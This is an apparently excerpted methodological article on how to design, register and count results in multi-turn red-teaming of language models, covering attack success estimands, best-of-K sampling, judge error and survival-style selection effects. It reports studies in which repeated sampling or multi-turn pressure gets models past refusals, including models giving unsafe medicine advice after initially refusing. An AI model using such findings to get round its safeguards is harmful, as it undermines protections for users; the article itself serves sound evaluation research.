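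Some targets answer with a question. The medication scenario has a branch for this, with a prepared list of other medicines, but the model might instead ask for the user's age or weight, which the list doesn't cover. Nepal and colleagues planned for a chatbot that only asked about the user's risk. The user would add a short, noncommittal answer to the start of the next message, at most once before the first recommendation of help and once afterwards. The case came up only once in 2,550 conversations, but the provision was still useful because without it somebody would have had to invent an answer in the middle of the study.

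Even a complete rule depends on the judge applying it correctly, and the judge's overall accuracy can be misleading. Nepal and colleagues had a second model label all the replies afterwards. The two judges agreed on whether a reply recommended help in 98.6% of cases. But among the 1,831 replies with text that had ended a series of declines, the second judge found a recommendation in 209, or 11.4%. Whenever the first judge missed a recommendation during a series, the series ended, so its misses were concentrated among these final replies. The researchers credited each affected conversation with one more decline, which changed no chatbot's average by more than 0.21. That correction may be too small, since a chatbot that hadn't stopped recommending help might have withstood several more declines. The transcripts can't be used to check this, because the user had already changed the subject.

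Some frameworks freeze the reply classifier, as Shen, Toyoda and Leung do in *AMT-X* (2026), so that identical conversations are always routed the same way. Conversations still vary from run to run because the target model's replies vary, and the frozen classifier correctly sends different replies down different branches.

### Who writes the probes

What a tester can register depends on who or what writes the messages. A template bank allows the most complete registration because the tester can post every message, the rule for filling in any blanks and the classes that lead to each message. Anyone can then check a transcript word by word. The main drawback is that the messages are stiff. Nepal and colleagues note that their scripted user declined in the same words every time, whereas real people explain themselves, soften or change their minds.

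*DailySafe* (2026) has 195 sets of prepared messages and sends each set in order, whatever the model replies. A fixed sequence like this needs no gates, but it suits only a test where the user's next message doesn't depend on the model's answer. *TurnFlow* (2026) compared three ways of running a simulated user and, on one type of task, counted how many of eight conversations stayed faithful to the planned scenario. None did when the simulating model paced itself, or when the researchers fixed what the user would do at each turn and left only the wording to the model. Six did when a rule chose the user's next move from the tested model's latest reply. Eight conversations are very few, but the difference is large, and it suggests that a tester can safely leave the wording to a model more often than the choice of move.

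When an attacking model writes its own messages, the tester can't register them, only the process that generates them. That process includes the model's exact version, its full instructions, the sampling settings and the code connecting the models. It also includes the information the attacker receives, because showing it the judges' scores would change the test. In *ADVERSA*, the attacking model ran at a temperature of 0.9 with at most 512 tokens per message, and it saw the target's replies but never the judges' scores.

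Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, show how much material a tester may need to save. They used Petri, an open-source tool in which an auditing model invents a scenario from a short instruction and plays it out with the target. Because Petri keeps changing, they stored separate copies of their instructions and judge prompts, including one prompt that the software assembles only at runtime and that no Petri release contains in full. They stored these files when they published their results, but a tester could do so before a study. Even then, providers may update or withdraw the models, which are commercial products.

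Petri normally lets the auditing model roll a conversation back and try something else. Ahlqvist and colleagues switched this off for their main tests, so that each audit produced one transcript. For comparison, they also ran audits with rollbacks on and a limit of 235 turns instead of 30. The typical audit of one target, Sonnet 4.6, then contained eight branches. Picking the branch with the most worrying behaviour gave a higher score than a single-branch audit on all three targets they compared. A plan that allows rollbacks therefore has to state how many are allowed and which branch counts as the result.

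A protocol leaves the most unspecified when the testers are human. A team can't fix a person's version or settings as it can a model's, but it can register a menu of permitted moves, a guide to which move follows which kind of reply, and the training that testers receive. The training could include practice transcripts, with a minimum level of agreement required before anyone starts. Testers then write their own wording, which is the skill they were hired for. This approach is better suited to measuring a rate than to finding surprises.

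### Keeping to the rule

Registering a rule does little good if the conversations don't follow it. Bugs can cause template software to depart from the rule, and an attacking model can also stop following its instructions.

The attacking model in *ADVERSA* was trained on single-turn examples. In preliminary runs of up to 30 turns, it began to abandon its objective and copy the target's friendly tone after about 15 turns. Between turns 20 and 30, it was thanking the target for its thoughtful insights. *ADVERSA* gives no rate for this drift and describes it in only one specially trained model, so the result shows that drift can happen but not how common it is. The remedy was to shorten the conversations to ten turns and instruct the attacker to stay on its objective. The attacker still declined three times to write an attack, each time when the target was Gemini 3.1 Pro.

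Ahlqvist and colleagues measured adherence and found that it can depend on the target. To make their audits look more like real use, they had the auditing model draft several versions of each message and revise them using criticism from a copy of the target model. Language model judges, which nobody had checked against human ratings, then scored how well each audit kept to its assigned purpose, from 0 to 1. With GPT-5.5 as the target, the score fell from 0.88 to 0.73, while the other three targets showed modest declines. GPT-5.5's criticisms mentioned the specific goal in only about 9% of cases, against 49% for Opus 4.8, so GPT-5.5's advice kept moving the audit away from its purpose. When Opus 4.8 wrote the criticisms instead, adherence recovered, though this test involved only ten audits. If the same procedure departs further from its plan with one model than with another, a difference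 in their failure rates may come partly from those departures.

Simulated users with narrower jobs do much better. In *RealCLI* (2026), which tests programming assistants, each probe has a written trigger condition, and a separate judge checks whether the simulated user followed the script. In 98.0% of conversations, the judge found no deviation that affected the evaluation. The failures included empty messages and probes that the simulated user never sent. For *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), people inspected 2,345 messages from a simulated user and found that 98.6% of those meant to convey task information did so. This rate is per message, so if errors are independent, about 13% of conversations with ten such messages would contain at least one faulty one.

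A tester can also catch errors before they reach the target. In *RoleFUZZER* (2026), a monitor checks each message from the simulated user against a list of criteria, such as whether it responds to the target's last message, and a message that fails goes back for rewriting. Because the monitor is then part of the protocol, the registration needs to include its instructions and a limit on rewrites. It should also specify how testers will handle conversations that go off course anyway, for instance by committing them to publish the failure rate with and without those conversations.

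## What an attack success rate measures

A team that follows its branching rule exactly can still choose which attack success rate to report. Suppose it runs 100 medication scenarios for three turns each, counting a failure whenever the model names a dose too soon but letting the conversation continue. The model fails in 10 conversations at the first turn, 12 at the second and 15 at the third. Some conversations fail more than once, so 25 contain at least one failure. The team then runs every scenario four more times, and 45 of the 100 scenarios have a failure in at least one of their five conversations. The team could accurately report an attack success rate of 10%, 15%, 25% or 45%.

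A study's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate, and the estimate is the number it gets from its data. If a registration names only "the attack success rate", the team can choose the estimand after seeing all the estimates. Readers who want to compare the tested model with another then can't tell which of the other model's figures to use.

### Four ways to count failures

Let *p* be the chance that the model fails in a particular scenario on one attempt. Let *Y*ₜ equal 1 if the reply at turn *t* is a failure and 0 if it isn't. P denotes probability over the choice of scenario and the randomness of the replies.

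| What counts | Estimand |
|---|---|
| Failure on one sample | average of *p* over the scenarios |
| Failure on at least one of *K* samples | average of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K* over the scenarios |
| Failure at turn *t* | P(*Y*ₜ = 1) |
| Failure at any turn up to the horizon *H* | P(*Y*ₜ = 1 for at least one *t* ≤ *H*) |

The formula for *K* samples works because (1 − *p*)^*K* is the chance that all *K* attempts pass, provided the attempts are independent and equally likely to fail.

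The rates at each turn don't determine the rate for the whole conversation. If 10, 12 and 15 of 100 conversations fail at turns one, two and three, the share that fail at least once could be as low as 15%, if every conversation that fails earlier also fails at turn three, or as high as 37%, if none fails twice. If the protocol ends a conversation at its first failure, the rate at turn three is conditional on the model not having failed in the first two turns.

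Sampling a scenario ten times, with five turns per conversation, gives the model 50 chances to fail, and allowing retries adds more. A protocol's budget is the number of turns, retries, restarts and repeated samples it allows per scenario, and an attack success rate is hard to interpret if this budget isn't stated.

### Goals, success criteria and conditions

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that published attack success rates often can't support the comparisons people make with them. Their example is a drug trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on standard care. Researchers use those estimates to compare survival in a wider population of patients. The comparison would be invalid if the 65% referred to survival after two years and the 40% to survival after three, and Chouldechova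 and colleagues found the equivalent mistake in well-cited work on attacks against language models.

They define the estimand using a threat model, an idea borrowed from computer security. Their threat model has three parts. The goals are the population of requests the tester wants to draw conclusions about. The success criteria determine which replies to a given request count as misbehaviour. The conditions cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints. For the medication test, the goals might be the dosing questions people ask about medicines sold without prescription. The success criterion would be naming a dose before asking about other medicines. The conditions would include the model version, the temperature, the branching rule and a limit of five turns with no retries.

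The tester also has to say how single attempts combine into a result for each scenario. Suppose a tester has two opening messages, and one works in 30 of 100 scenarios while the other works in a different 30. At least one message works in 60% of the scenarios, but the best single message works in only 30%. Some studies call the first kind of figure "top-1", and others use that label for the second. If the tester picks the best message using the same scenarios that supply the final rate, the rate will tend to be higher than it would be on new scenarios.

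Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for a meaningful comparison. Conceptual coherence means that comparing the estimands would support the claim. Measurement validity means that the reported rates measure those estimands. A precise definition doesn't guarantee either one. A team could define misbehaviour as any reply containing the word "hibiscus" and count such replies without error, but the count would be unrelated to safety.

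Validity also fails when scenarios don't test what they are labeled as testing. In an earlier study, models complied with 31% to 52% of 160 supposedly harmful requests at the first attempt, without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests under "political activities", they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's usage policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would clearly be acceptable. A high success rate in that category is therefore poor evidence that a model breaks the policy.

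Comparing categories is also risky if the tester hasn't matched their difficulty. A model may fail more often on crime than on hate speech because the crime scenarios were easier to fail. The comparison makes more sense if the tester samples both sets from real use, since the difference then reflects how often users encounter each kind of failure.

### One attempt against 392

The clearest mismatch that Chouldechova and colleagues found was in a study of Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023. The study reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival. Its researchers generated one response per request for the rival. For their own attack, they generated 392 responses per request (eight under each of 49 sampling settings), and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. The 31% therefore estimates success on one sample, while the 89% estimates something close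 to success on at least one of 392.

If a request has a success chance of only *p* = 0.01 on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.01)³⁹² ≈ 0.98.

Even if each attempt has only a *p* = 0.001 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent attempts is about 0.32. We therefore can't tell from the two rates which attack was better. A fairer comparison would have given the rival attack 392 attempts too.

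Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much of the gain came from the sampling settings. They collected 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of the 49 settings. The one-sample success rate stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 samples rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but more went from almost no chance of success to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the one-sample average, but over 49 attempts many of the requests with a small chance succeeded at least once.

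They also sent the 160 requests from the earlier study to Llama 2 7B without any attack, sampling 50 responses to each at a temperature of 2. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 attack methods in the earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The judges weren't identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Some of the 160 requests were harmless, so the 83% isn't a measure of danger. But anyone who reports a best-of-50 rate for an attack ought to show that the attack beats sending the plain request 50 times.

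Nguyen and colleagues found a similar gap with 50 other requests. With one attempt per request, none of their three judges rated any of Llama 2 7B's responses a success. After 100 attempts per request, the share of requests with at least one success was 50%, 80% or 100%, depending on the judge. One author estimated the share at about 42% from an informal reading.

These models are old, but the same arithmetic applies to newer ones. A newer model may well have a much smaller chance of failing on each attempt, but unless that chance is zero, enough attempts will still produce a high attack success rate.

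The choice between the one-sample rate and the best-of-*K* rate should depend on whom the test represents. A patient who asks about a painkiller will probably ask once or twice, so the one-sample rate is closer to what the patient faces. Someone who automates an attack can try thousands of times and needs only one success, so the best-of-*K* rate is more relevant. The tester should choose the estimand before seeing which one makes the model look better.

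### Why the average doesn't predict the rate at larger budgets

Two models can both fail on 10% of single attempts but differ in how those failures are spread across scenarios. Suppose the first has a 10% chance of failing on each attempt in every scenario, while the second always fails in one scenario out of ten and never fails in the others. After ten attempts per scenario, the first will have failed at least once in about 65% of scenarios (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65), and the second in 10%. A team that knows only the average single-attempt rate therefore can't calculate the ten-attempt rate from it.

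The number of attempts allowed can reverse a comparison between attacks. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The attack with the lower success rate on a single attempt had the higher success rate by 15 attempts.

Feng and colleagues propose estimating the spread from a small number of attempts and extrapolating. They assume that the success chances across scenarios follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *a* and *b*. For a large number of attempts *N*, the rate is then approximately

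1 − *C* × *N*^(−*a*),

where *C* is a constant that depends on *a* and *b*. A small *a* means that many scenarios have a success chance close to zero, so the rate climbs slowly. If the team has already measured the rate at *n* attempts, it can avoid estimating *C*:

rate at *N* ≈ 1 − (1 − rate at *n*) × (*n*/*N*)^*a*.

For example, if the rate is 60% at 100 attempts and *a* = 0.4, the predicted rate at 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or about 84%. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, predictions from 100 attempts differed from the true rate at 1,000 by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

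This method could save a red team a lot of money, but it assumes that attempts are independent and have a fixed chance of success, which isn't true when an attacker learns from each refusal. The fitted values are also specific to one set of scenarios, one attack, one target model and one judge. A team that uses the method should say so in its registration, because "the rate at 1,000 attempts" would otherwise sound like an observed result.

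### Equal budgets and stricter judges

Budgets matter even more over several turns, where a tester can also spend them on retrying a message or starting again. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, ran five published multi-turn attack methods on the same 159 scenarios. They first gave each method the generous budget from its original paper, with up to 50 exchanges, and scored it with its own judge. They then limited every method to ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. Separately, they counted a success only if three judges all agreed. The results for GPT-4o were:

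| Method | Own budget, own judge | Equal budget, own judge | Own budget, three judges | Equal budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| B | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| C | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| D | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| E | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

With equal budgets, method D moved from fourth place to first, and method C from third to last. Method E's rate fell by more than half. Method D's rate rose by five points, which could be due to chance in 159 scenarios. On GPT-5, the budget had a larger effect on method A, whose rate fell from 81.1% to 45.9%.

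Nguyen and colleagues also saw two attacks switch rank when the budget changed. On the model Vicuna, the first attack succeeded 64% of the time and the second 32% under the original settings. When both could produce at most five responses, the first attack's success rate fell to 16% and the second's rose to 66%. The researchers had also cut the first attack from five parallel searches to one, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

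Comparisons at equal budgets can still be unfair. Two attacks that each use ten exchanges with the target model may need very different numbers of calls to an attacking model or a judge. An attack designed for long searches may also perform poorly at ten exchanges and very well at 50. Nguyen and colleagues suggest plotting success against the budget, which avoids choosing a single limit that favours one method. The registration can still name one point on the curve as the main result.

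Requiring all three judges to agree can only lower the success rate or leave it unchanged, but the size of the fall is surprising. The rate dropped from 86.8% to 17.6% for method C but only from 74.2% to 64.8% for method D. Part of the difference may come from how the conversations ended. A method's own judge can signal success and stop a conversation that might have satisfied the other judges a few turns later, and running the three judges on the saved transcript can't recover those missing turns.

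### When the judge is wrong

Unanimity among judges is also no guarantee that they are right. To see how judge error changes a rate, let *α* be the true share of failures. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly marks as failures. For a single sample, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected reported rate as

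TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*).

In their example, two systems both fail half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. One system nevertheless gets an expected score of 0.60 and the other 0.46. This happens if the judge catches 90% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its acceptable replies, while for the second system the figures are 76% and 16%:

0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

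0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46

A fair comparison therefore requires the judge to make the same kinds of errors on both models, as well as being equally accurate overall. With real models, the choice of judge can change which one looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language model judge gave 64% and 36%.

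If a team knows the judge's error rates, it can turn the formula round:

*α* = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5 for the first system and also 0.5 for the second. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) develops a correction based on the judge's sensitivity (TPR) and specificity (1 − FPR), together with a confidence interval. The correction requires accurate estimates of these rates, so people have to label a sample of replies, preferably from each target model, because the judge may err differently on each. A weak judge also makes the result very uncertain, because the formula then divides by a small number.

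A simpler correction multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are real failures. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), this removed about 16% of the rate reported by a classifier that flagged too many replies. The correction doesn't help when judges miss failures, which was the main problem with the language models tested as judges there. The paper recommends reporting both precision and the share of failures caught, measured on human-labelled replies.

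Judge errors also accumulate when one flagged reply is enough to count a scenario as a failure. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that wrongly flags 1% of acceptable replies. If each scenario has 50 independent replies, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail about 39.5% of scenarios (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Ten five-turn conversations produce 50 replies, so a judge that seems excellent on single replies may be unusable for a best-of-ten rate.

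*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) offers evidence that this happens in practice. The researchers collected human labels for 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and people rated only 1,437 of them harmful. In one comparison of attacks, the method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for the judge's precision. That method works by generating many responses, so the judge has many chances to make a mistake.

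The same study found that four other safety judges did little better than chance on a balanced set of these responses. They would do better in everyday use, because the sample left out the plain refusals that the first judge had already classified as safe. The judges also tended to fail on the same responses, which is a bigger problem for the three-judge rule, because requiring agreement removes only the errors that judges don't share. One judge was right about 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time when all the others were wrong. If their mistakes had been independent, the two figures would have been about the same.

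The researchers suggest collecting several flagged responses for each scenario instead of stopping at the first, which makes it more likely that at least one is a real failure. But if the tester counts a scenario only after, say, three flagged responses, the estimand changes, so the registration has to include that number too.

### How long the conversation should run

The horizon matters more than any other part of the budget in multi-turn testing. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models playing AI companions, such as friends or romantic partners, in 1,300 settings. Another language model simulated the user and tried to provoke a particular harmful behaviour. The researchers generated a new set of conversations at each of four lengths, and a judge labelled a conversation unsafe if the companion clearly showed that behaviour anywhere in it.

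| Turns | Average unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.80% |
| 3 | 19.71% |
| 5 | 25.08% |
| 7 | 28.14% |

A single-turn test would have produced about a third of the seven-turn rate. The average rate rose more slowly as conversations got longer, but it was still rising when the test stopped. Two models had lower rates at seven turns than at five, by 0.09 and 0.51 percentage points. Their rates couldn't have fallen if the researchers had continued the same conversations and kept the same labels, because a failure at turn four still counts as a failure by turn seven. With fresh conversations, chance alone can produce drops this small.

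Among the seven-turn conversations that became unsafe, 16.42% did so at the first turn and 56.44% by the third. Multiplying by the overall failure rate of 28.14% gives a failure rate of about 4.6% by turn one and 15.9% by turn three. Conversations planned to last one or three turns failed more often, at 9.80% and 19.71% respectively. The simulated user may have pressed harder when the conversation was short, or the judge, which had to cite evidence for its verdict, may sometimes have cited a clearer example from later in a long conversation and missed an earlier one. Because "failure by turn three" and "failure in a three-turn conversation" are different estimands, a registration should specify which one is being measured and whether the simulated user is told how many messages remain.

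The unsafe rates also depend heavily on the simulated user. In a smaller test on three of the companion models, Liao and colleagues tried four simulated users and got overall rates from 5.13% to 18.65%. They chose the one with the highest rate for the main study, which makes sense for finding weaknesses. The 28.14% therefore describes companions under deliberate pressure, and ordinary users would probably see fewer failures. The choice of judge mattered less, with rates from 13.70% to 18.65%, compared with 17.27% from human labels.

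Longer conversations also lose slightly more data. The simulated user's own safety filter ended 111 of the 13,000 one-turn conversations and 262 of the 13,000 seven-turn ones, and the researchers excluded these. The exclusions are too few to change the overall results, but a longer test with a stricter filter could lose many of its most severe conversations.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) chose a shorter horizon in *JMedEthicBench*, testing 22 models on Japanese medical ethics using 2,345 three-turn conversations. Unlike many studies, they gave reasons for their cut-off. In their dataset, 74.31% of conversations had finished or reached their goal within three turns, and a common length made comparisons easier and kept costs down. Those reasons are reasonable, but about a quarter of the conversations would have gone on longer, and the models might have ranked differently in those. Liu, Li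 and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't tested conversations of five to seven turns.

The median safety score, on a scale where 10 is safest, fell from about 9.5 at the first turn to 6.5 at the second and 5.5 at the third. These conversations begin with harmless questions and move towards harmful ones, so the third message is usually a harder test than the first. The drop therefore combines the effect of a more harmful request with any weakening of the models' safeguards as the conversation continues. To separate the two, a tester could send the final request on its own as well as after the earlier turns.

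Averaging over turns can also hide a failure. In one conversation that Liu and colleagues show in full, the turns scored 10, 6 and 1. The average of 5.7 suggests a middling performance, but the model fully complied with a harmful request at the end. The paper also reports scores for each turn, so readers can see the decline. A study of whether a model ever gives dangerous advice should use the any-turn rate as its main result, because earlier harmless answers don't make up for a dangerous one.

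A pilot can show whether most failures have appeared by the proposed horizon. Nepal and colleagues lengthened their horizon after such a pilot. If resources allow, the tester can run every conversation to the longest horizon and record the turn of the first failure, which also gives the any-turn rate at every earlier cut-off. The registration then only has to name the cut-off for the main result.

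## How gates select the cases that reach later turns

A failure rate at turn three covers only the conversations that reached that turn, and in a conditional protocol the target model's own replies determine which ones do. Suppose a tester wants to know whether two models keep refusing in the painkiller scenarios, and sends a follow-up probe only when the first reply is a refusal. Model A refuses in 90 of 100 scenarios and model B in 40. Model B's 40 are probably the scenarios in which almost any model would refuse and keep refusing. Model A gets the follow-up in those and in 50 harder ones. Model B can therefore have the lower failure rate after the follow-up even if it would do worse than model A in every scenario.

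Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare only patients who survived. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, explains that a treatment that improves survival can save more weak patients than the control. The treated survivors are then frailer on average, so a good treatment can look bad. The usual advice is not to condition on a post-treatment variable, which means not selecting or adjusting cases by anything the treatment may have changed. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) warns that social scientists often condition on such variables without noticing, for instance when they drop some of their subjects. In a red-team comparison, the choice of model corresponds to the treatment, and passing the gate is the post-treatment variable.

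Selection can produce a difference between groups where there is no effect. *Defining and Estimating Intervention Effects* describes a trial in which an aggressive treatment prevents some cases of kidney failure but has no effect on any patient's risk of a heart attack. Among the patients who develop kidney failure, the probability of a heart attack differs by 0.06 between the two arms because the treatment changes which patients develop kidney failure.

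### A reversal in medical conversations

*TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) is in effect a larger and more serious version of the painkiller test. In each of its 500 scenarios, a user describes a dangerous condition, such as a dental abscess with facial swelling, says they plan to treat it without a doctor, and asks which medicine to take. Two more user messages pursue the same request. A language model drafted the scenarios, and two physicians reviewed all 500. Every model received the same user messages regardless of its replies, although it saw its own earlier replies in the conversation history.

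Eight models went through all the scenarios, which gave 4,000 conversations and 12,000 replies. The judge, GPT-4o, labelled a reply unsafe if it recommended or confirmed a medicine, gave a dose, proposed a usable alternative or helped the user obtain one, even if the reply also included a warning. It labelled replies "leaky" if they gave relevant information about medicines but no usable guidance, and labelled the rest safe.

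The judge found 26.4% of first replies unsafe, then 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies. At least one reply was unsafe in 71.6% of conversations. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe reply, 1,789 (61.4%) later had an unsafe reply, which Jamil and Schmitt call collapse. Grok 4.3 had the lowest collapse rate, at 24.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 96.2%.

The two physicians also labelled a random sample of 400 conversations, 50 from each model, without knowing which model had written the replies or how the judge had labelled them. The judge matched their final labels on 94.3% of replies, and its errors were mostly too lenient. It found unsafe advice in 66.0% of the sampled conversations, compared with 70.5% for the physicians, so the overall figure of 71.6% is probably a little low.

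Ranking the models by unsafe advice at any turn gives almost the same order as ranking them by collapse. Only one pair changes places:

| | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek v4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe first reply | 275 of 500 (55.0%) | 124 of 500 (24.8%) |
| Unsafe later, after a safe first reply | 174 of 219 (79.5%) | 304 of 371 (81.9%) |
| Unsafe later, after a leaky or unsafe first reply | 276 of 281 (98.2%) | 125 of 129 (96.9%) |
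| Unsafe later, all conversations | 450 of 500 (90.0%) | 429 of 500 (85.8%) |
| Unsafe at any turn | 453 of 500 (90.6%) | 433 of 500 (86.6%) |

Llama is worse at the first turn, over the later turns and over the whole conversation. It looks better only after a safe first reply, which it gave in far fewer scenarios. Those 219 scenarios are probably easier than average. Across the eight models, 9.8% of first replies about abdominal emergencies were unsafe, and 54.0% of the conversations that started safely collapsed. For urinary and kidney infections, the figures were 42.0% and 67.8%. The kinds of scenario with more unsafe first replies thus tended to have more collapses later, and the collapse rate of a model that often fails at the first turn leaves out many of these harder scenarios.

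Still, the reversal is only 2.4 percentage points, and chance could easily account for it, since the 95% intervals overlap heavily (74.1–84.7% for Llama, 78.0–85.7% for DeepSeek). Selection also doesn't explain every change of rank. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave fewer unsafe first replies than GPT-5.4 Mini (25.8% against 33.8%) but collapsed much more often (96.2% against 70.9%). Selection is unlikely to produce a gap that large from such similar starting groups, so Gemini does seem to collapse more easily. Jamil and Schmitt advise against using the collapse rate alone as a ranking.

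*TAF-MED* selects cases only in its analysis. Every conversation ran for three turns whatever the model said, so anyone can calculate the later failure rate for all 500 scenarios. A gated protocol that stopped at the first leaky or unsafe reply would have no later replies for 281 of Llama's conversations and 129 of DeepSeek's. The collapse rates would then be the only evidence about the later turns, and the tester couldn't calculate the failure rates for all 500 scenarios, which were 90.0% and 85.8%.

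### Why survivors fail less often

Selection also distorts the results for a single model. In a hypothetical set of 2,000 scenarios, half are fragile and half are robust. At every turn, the model has a 50% chance of failing in a fragile scenario and a 10% chance in a robust one. The protocol ends a conversation at the model's first failure.

| Turn | Fragile scenarios left | Robust scenarios left | Failures at this turn | Failure rate |
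|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 30% |
| 2 | 500 | 900 | 340 | 24% |
| 3 | 250 | 810 | 206 | 19% |

The overall failure rate drops by more than a third, although it doesn't fall within any scenario. Conversations in the fragile scenarios drop out faster, so their share of the remaining conversations falls from half to under a quarter. A tester who saw only the last column might conclude that the model becomes more resistant as the conversation goes on.

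Statisticians describe such data with the vocabulary of survival analysis, which they developed for questions like how long patients live after a diagnosis. Let *T* be the turn at which a conversation first fails. The hazard at turn *t* is the chance of failing at that turn among conversations that haven't failed before it:

*h*(*t*) = P(*T* = *t* | *T* ≥ *t*).

Survival is the chance of getting past turn *t* without any failure, and it is the product of the chances of getting through each turn:

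*S*(*t*) = P(*T* > *t*) = (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*t*)).

In the example, the hazards are 0.30, 0.24 and 0.19, so survival after three turns is about 0.43. The any-turn failure rate is one minus survival, or about 57%. Survival is measured over every scenario that started, so selection doesn't distort it the way it distorts the hazard.

A conversation that is still safe at the horizon is censored, which means that its first failure, if there is one, comes at some unknown later turn. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a study of safety training for models that take images as well as text, treats conversations that stay safe for ten turns as censored. It estimates survival with the Kaplan–Meier method, which multiplies together, turn by turn, the share of conversations under observation that didn't fail. The method assumes that conversations that drop out early would have been as likely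 to fail later as those that remain. A fixed horizon is consistent with this assumption, but a safety filter on the simulated user, like the one in Liao and colleagues' companion test, violates it because the filter cuts off the most severe conversations first.

Comparing the hazards of two groups raises the same problem as comparing models A and B. According to *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, the characteristics of the patients still at risk change differently in the treatment and control groups. Groups that were equivalent at the start of a trial therefore don't stay equivalent. In an influential 2010 commentary, the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán argued that a treatment that is harmful throughout a study could look beneficial late in it, once the treatment had removed the most susceptible patients. *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations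 and case studies* (2025) shows that statisticians still debate how much this matters in practice. The distortion should be largest where cases differ greatly in risk and many fail early, and both conditions seem common in red-teaming.

### Does drift protect a conversation?

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, applied survival analysis to nine language models. They asked questions with known answers and followed each with up to eight messages that pushed the model to change its answer. They counted the first wrong answer as the failure. They kept only the conversations where the model's initial answer was correct, which left 36,951 turns.

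Li and colleagues also measured how far the topic moved. An embedding model turns each user message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the drift between two consecutive messages is one minus the cosine similarity of their lists. Cumulative drift is the running total. An abrupt change from one message to the next sharply raised the hazard, by a factor of about 4.7 for GPT-4o, but cumulative drift lowered it. They called cumulative drift "protective" and suggested that models adapt as a conversation moves along.

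Selection could produce the same pattern without adaptation. For example, each of the same 2,000 scenarios could start with one of two opening messages. A gentle opening causes no failures, while an abrupt one makes half of the fragile conversations and a tenth of the robust ones fail. Both groups then get the same second message, with the usual chances of failure.

After the gentle opening, 600 of 2,000 conversations (30%) fail at the second message. After the abrupt opening, 340 of the remaining 1,400 (24%) fail. The hazard is about a fifth lower after abrupt drift because the drift had already removed fragile conversations, not because it protected the rest. By the end of the second turn, 47% of the conversations with the abrupt opening have failed, against 30% of those with the gentle one. Li and colleagues' results give some reason to expect this early removal, since abrupt drift was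 the strongest cause of failure they found.

They concluded that the effect wasn't a statistical artefact. Their first analysis used a Cox model, which assumes that a factor multiplies the hazard by the same amount at every turn. They checked it against an accelerated failure time model, which doesn't need that assumption and estimates how much a factor lengthens or shortens the time to failure. In that model, cumulative drift made the time to failure 1.4 to 2.6 times as long. This is good evidence that the Cox assumption didn't create the effect, but it doesn't rule out selection, because both analyses use the same conversations and neither includes a measure of how fragile each conversation was at the start.

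The second analysis may have a further weakness. It summarises each conversation's drift in a few numbers, and cumulative drift can only grow as a conversation continues. If the summaries stop at the first failure, longer conversations will have larger totals just because they are longer.

The paper also treats the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift as high-risk. Their median survival was 4.2 rounds, against about 7.8 or more for low-risk conversations, which seems to conflict with the finding that cumulative drift is protective. Both findings can hold because conversations with abrupt shifts also build up large totals, and the hazard model separates the two kinds of drift while the simple grouping doesn't. Whether cumulative drift appears protective therefore depends on what the analysis holds fixed.

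Selection may explain the result, but models may also adapt, and the data can't separate the two effects. A better test would randomly assign the amount of early drift and compare the share of all conversations that had failed by turn eight. Li and colleagues' first filter kept only correct first answers, so they compared nine models on nine different sets of questions. A weaker model's set probably contains more of the questions that it found easy.

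### When the gate makes mistakes

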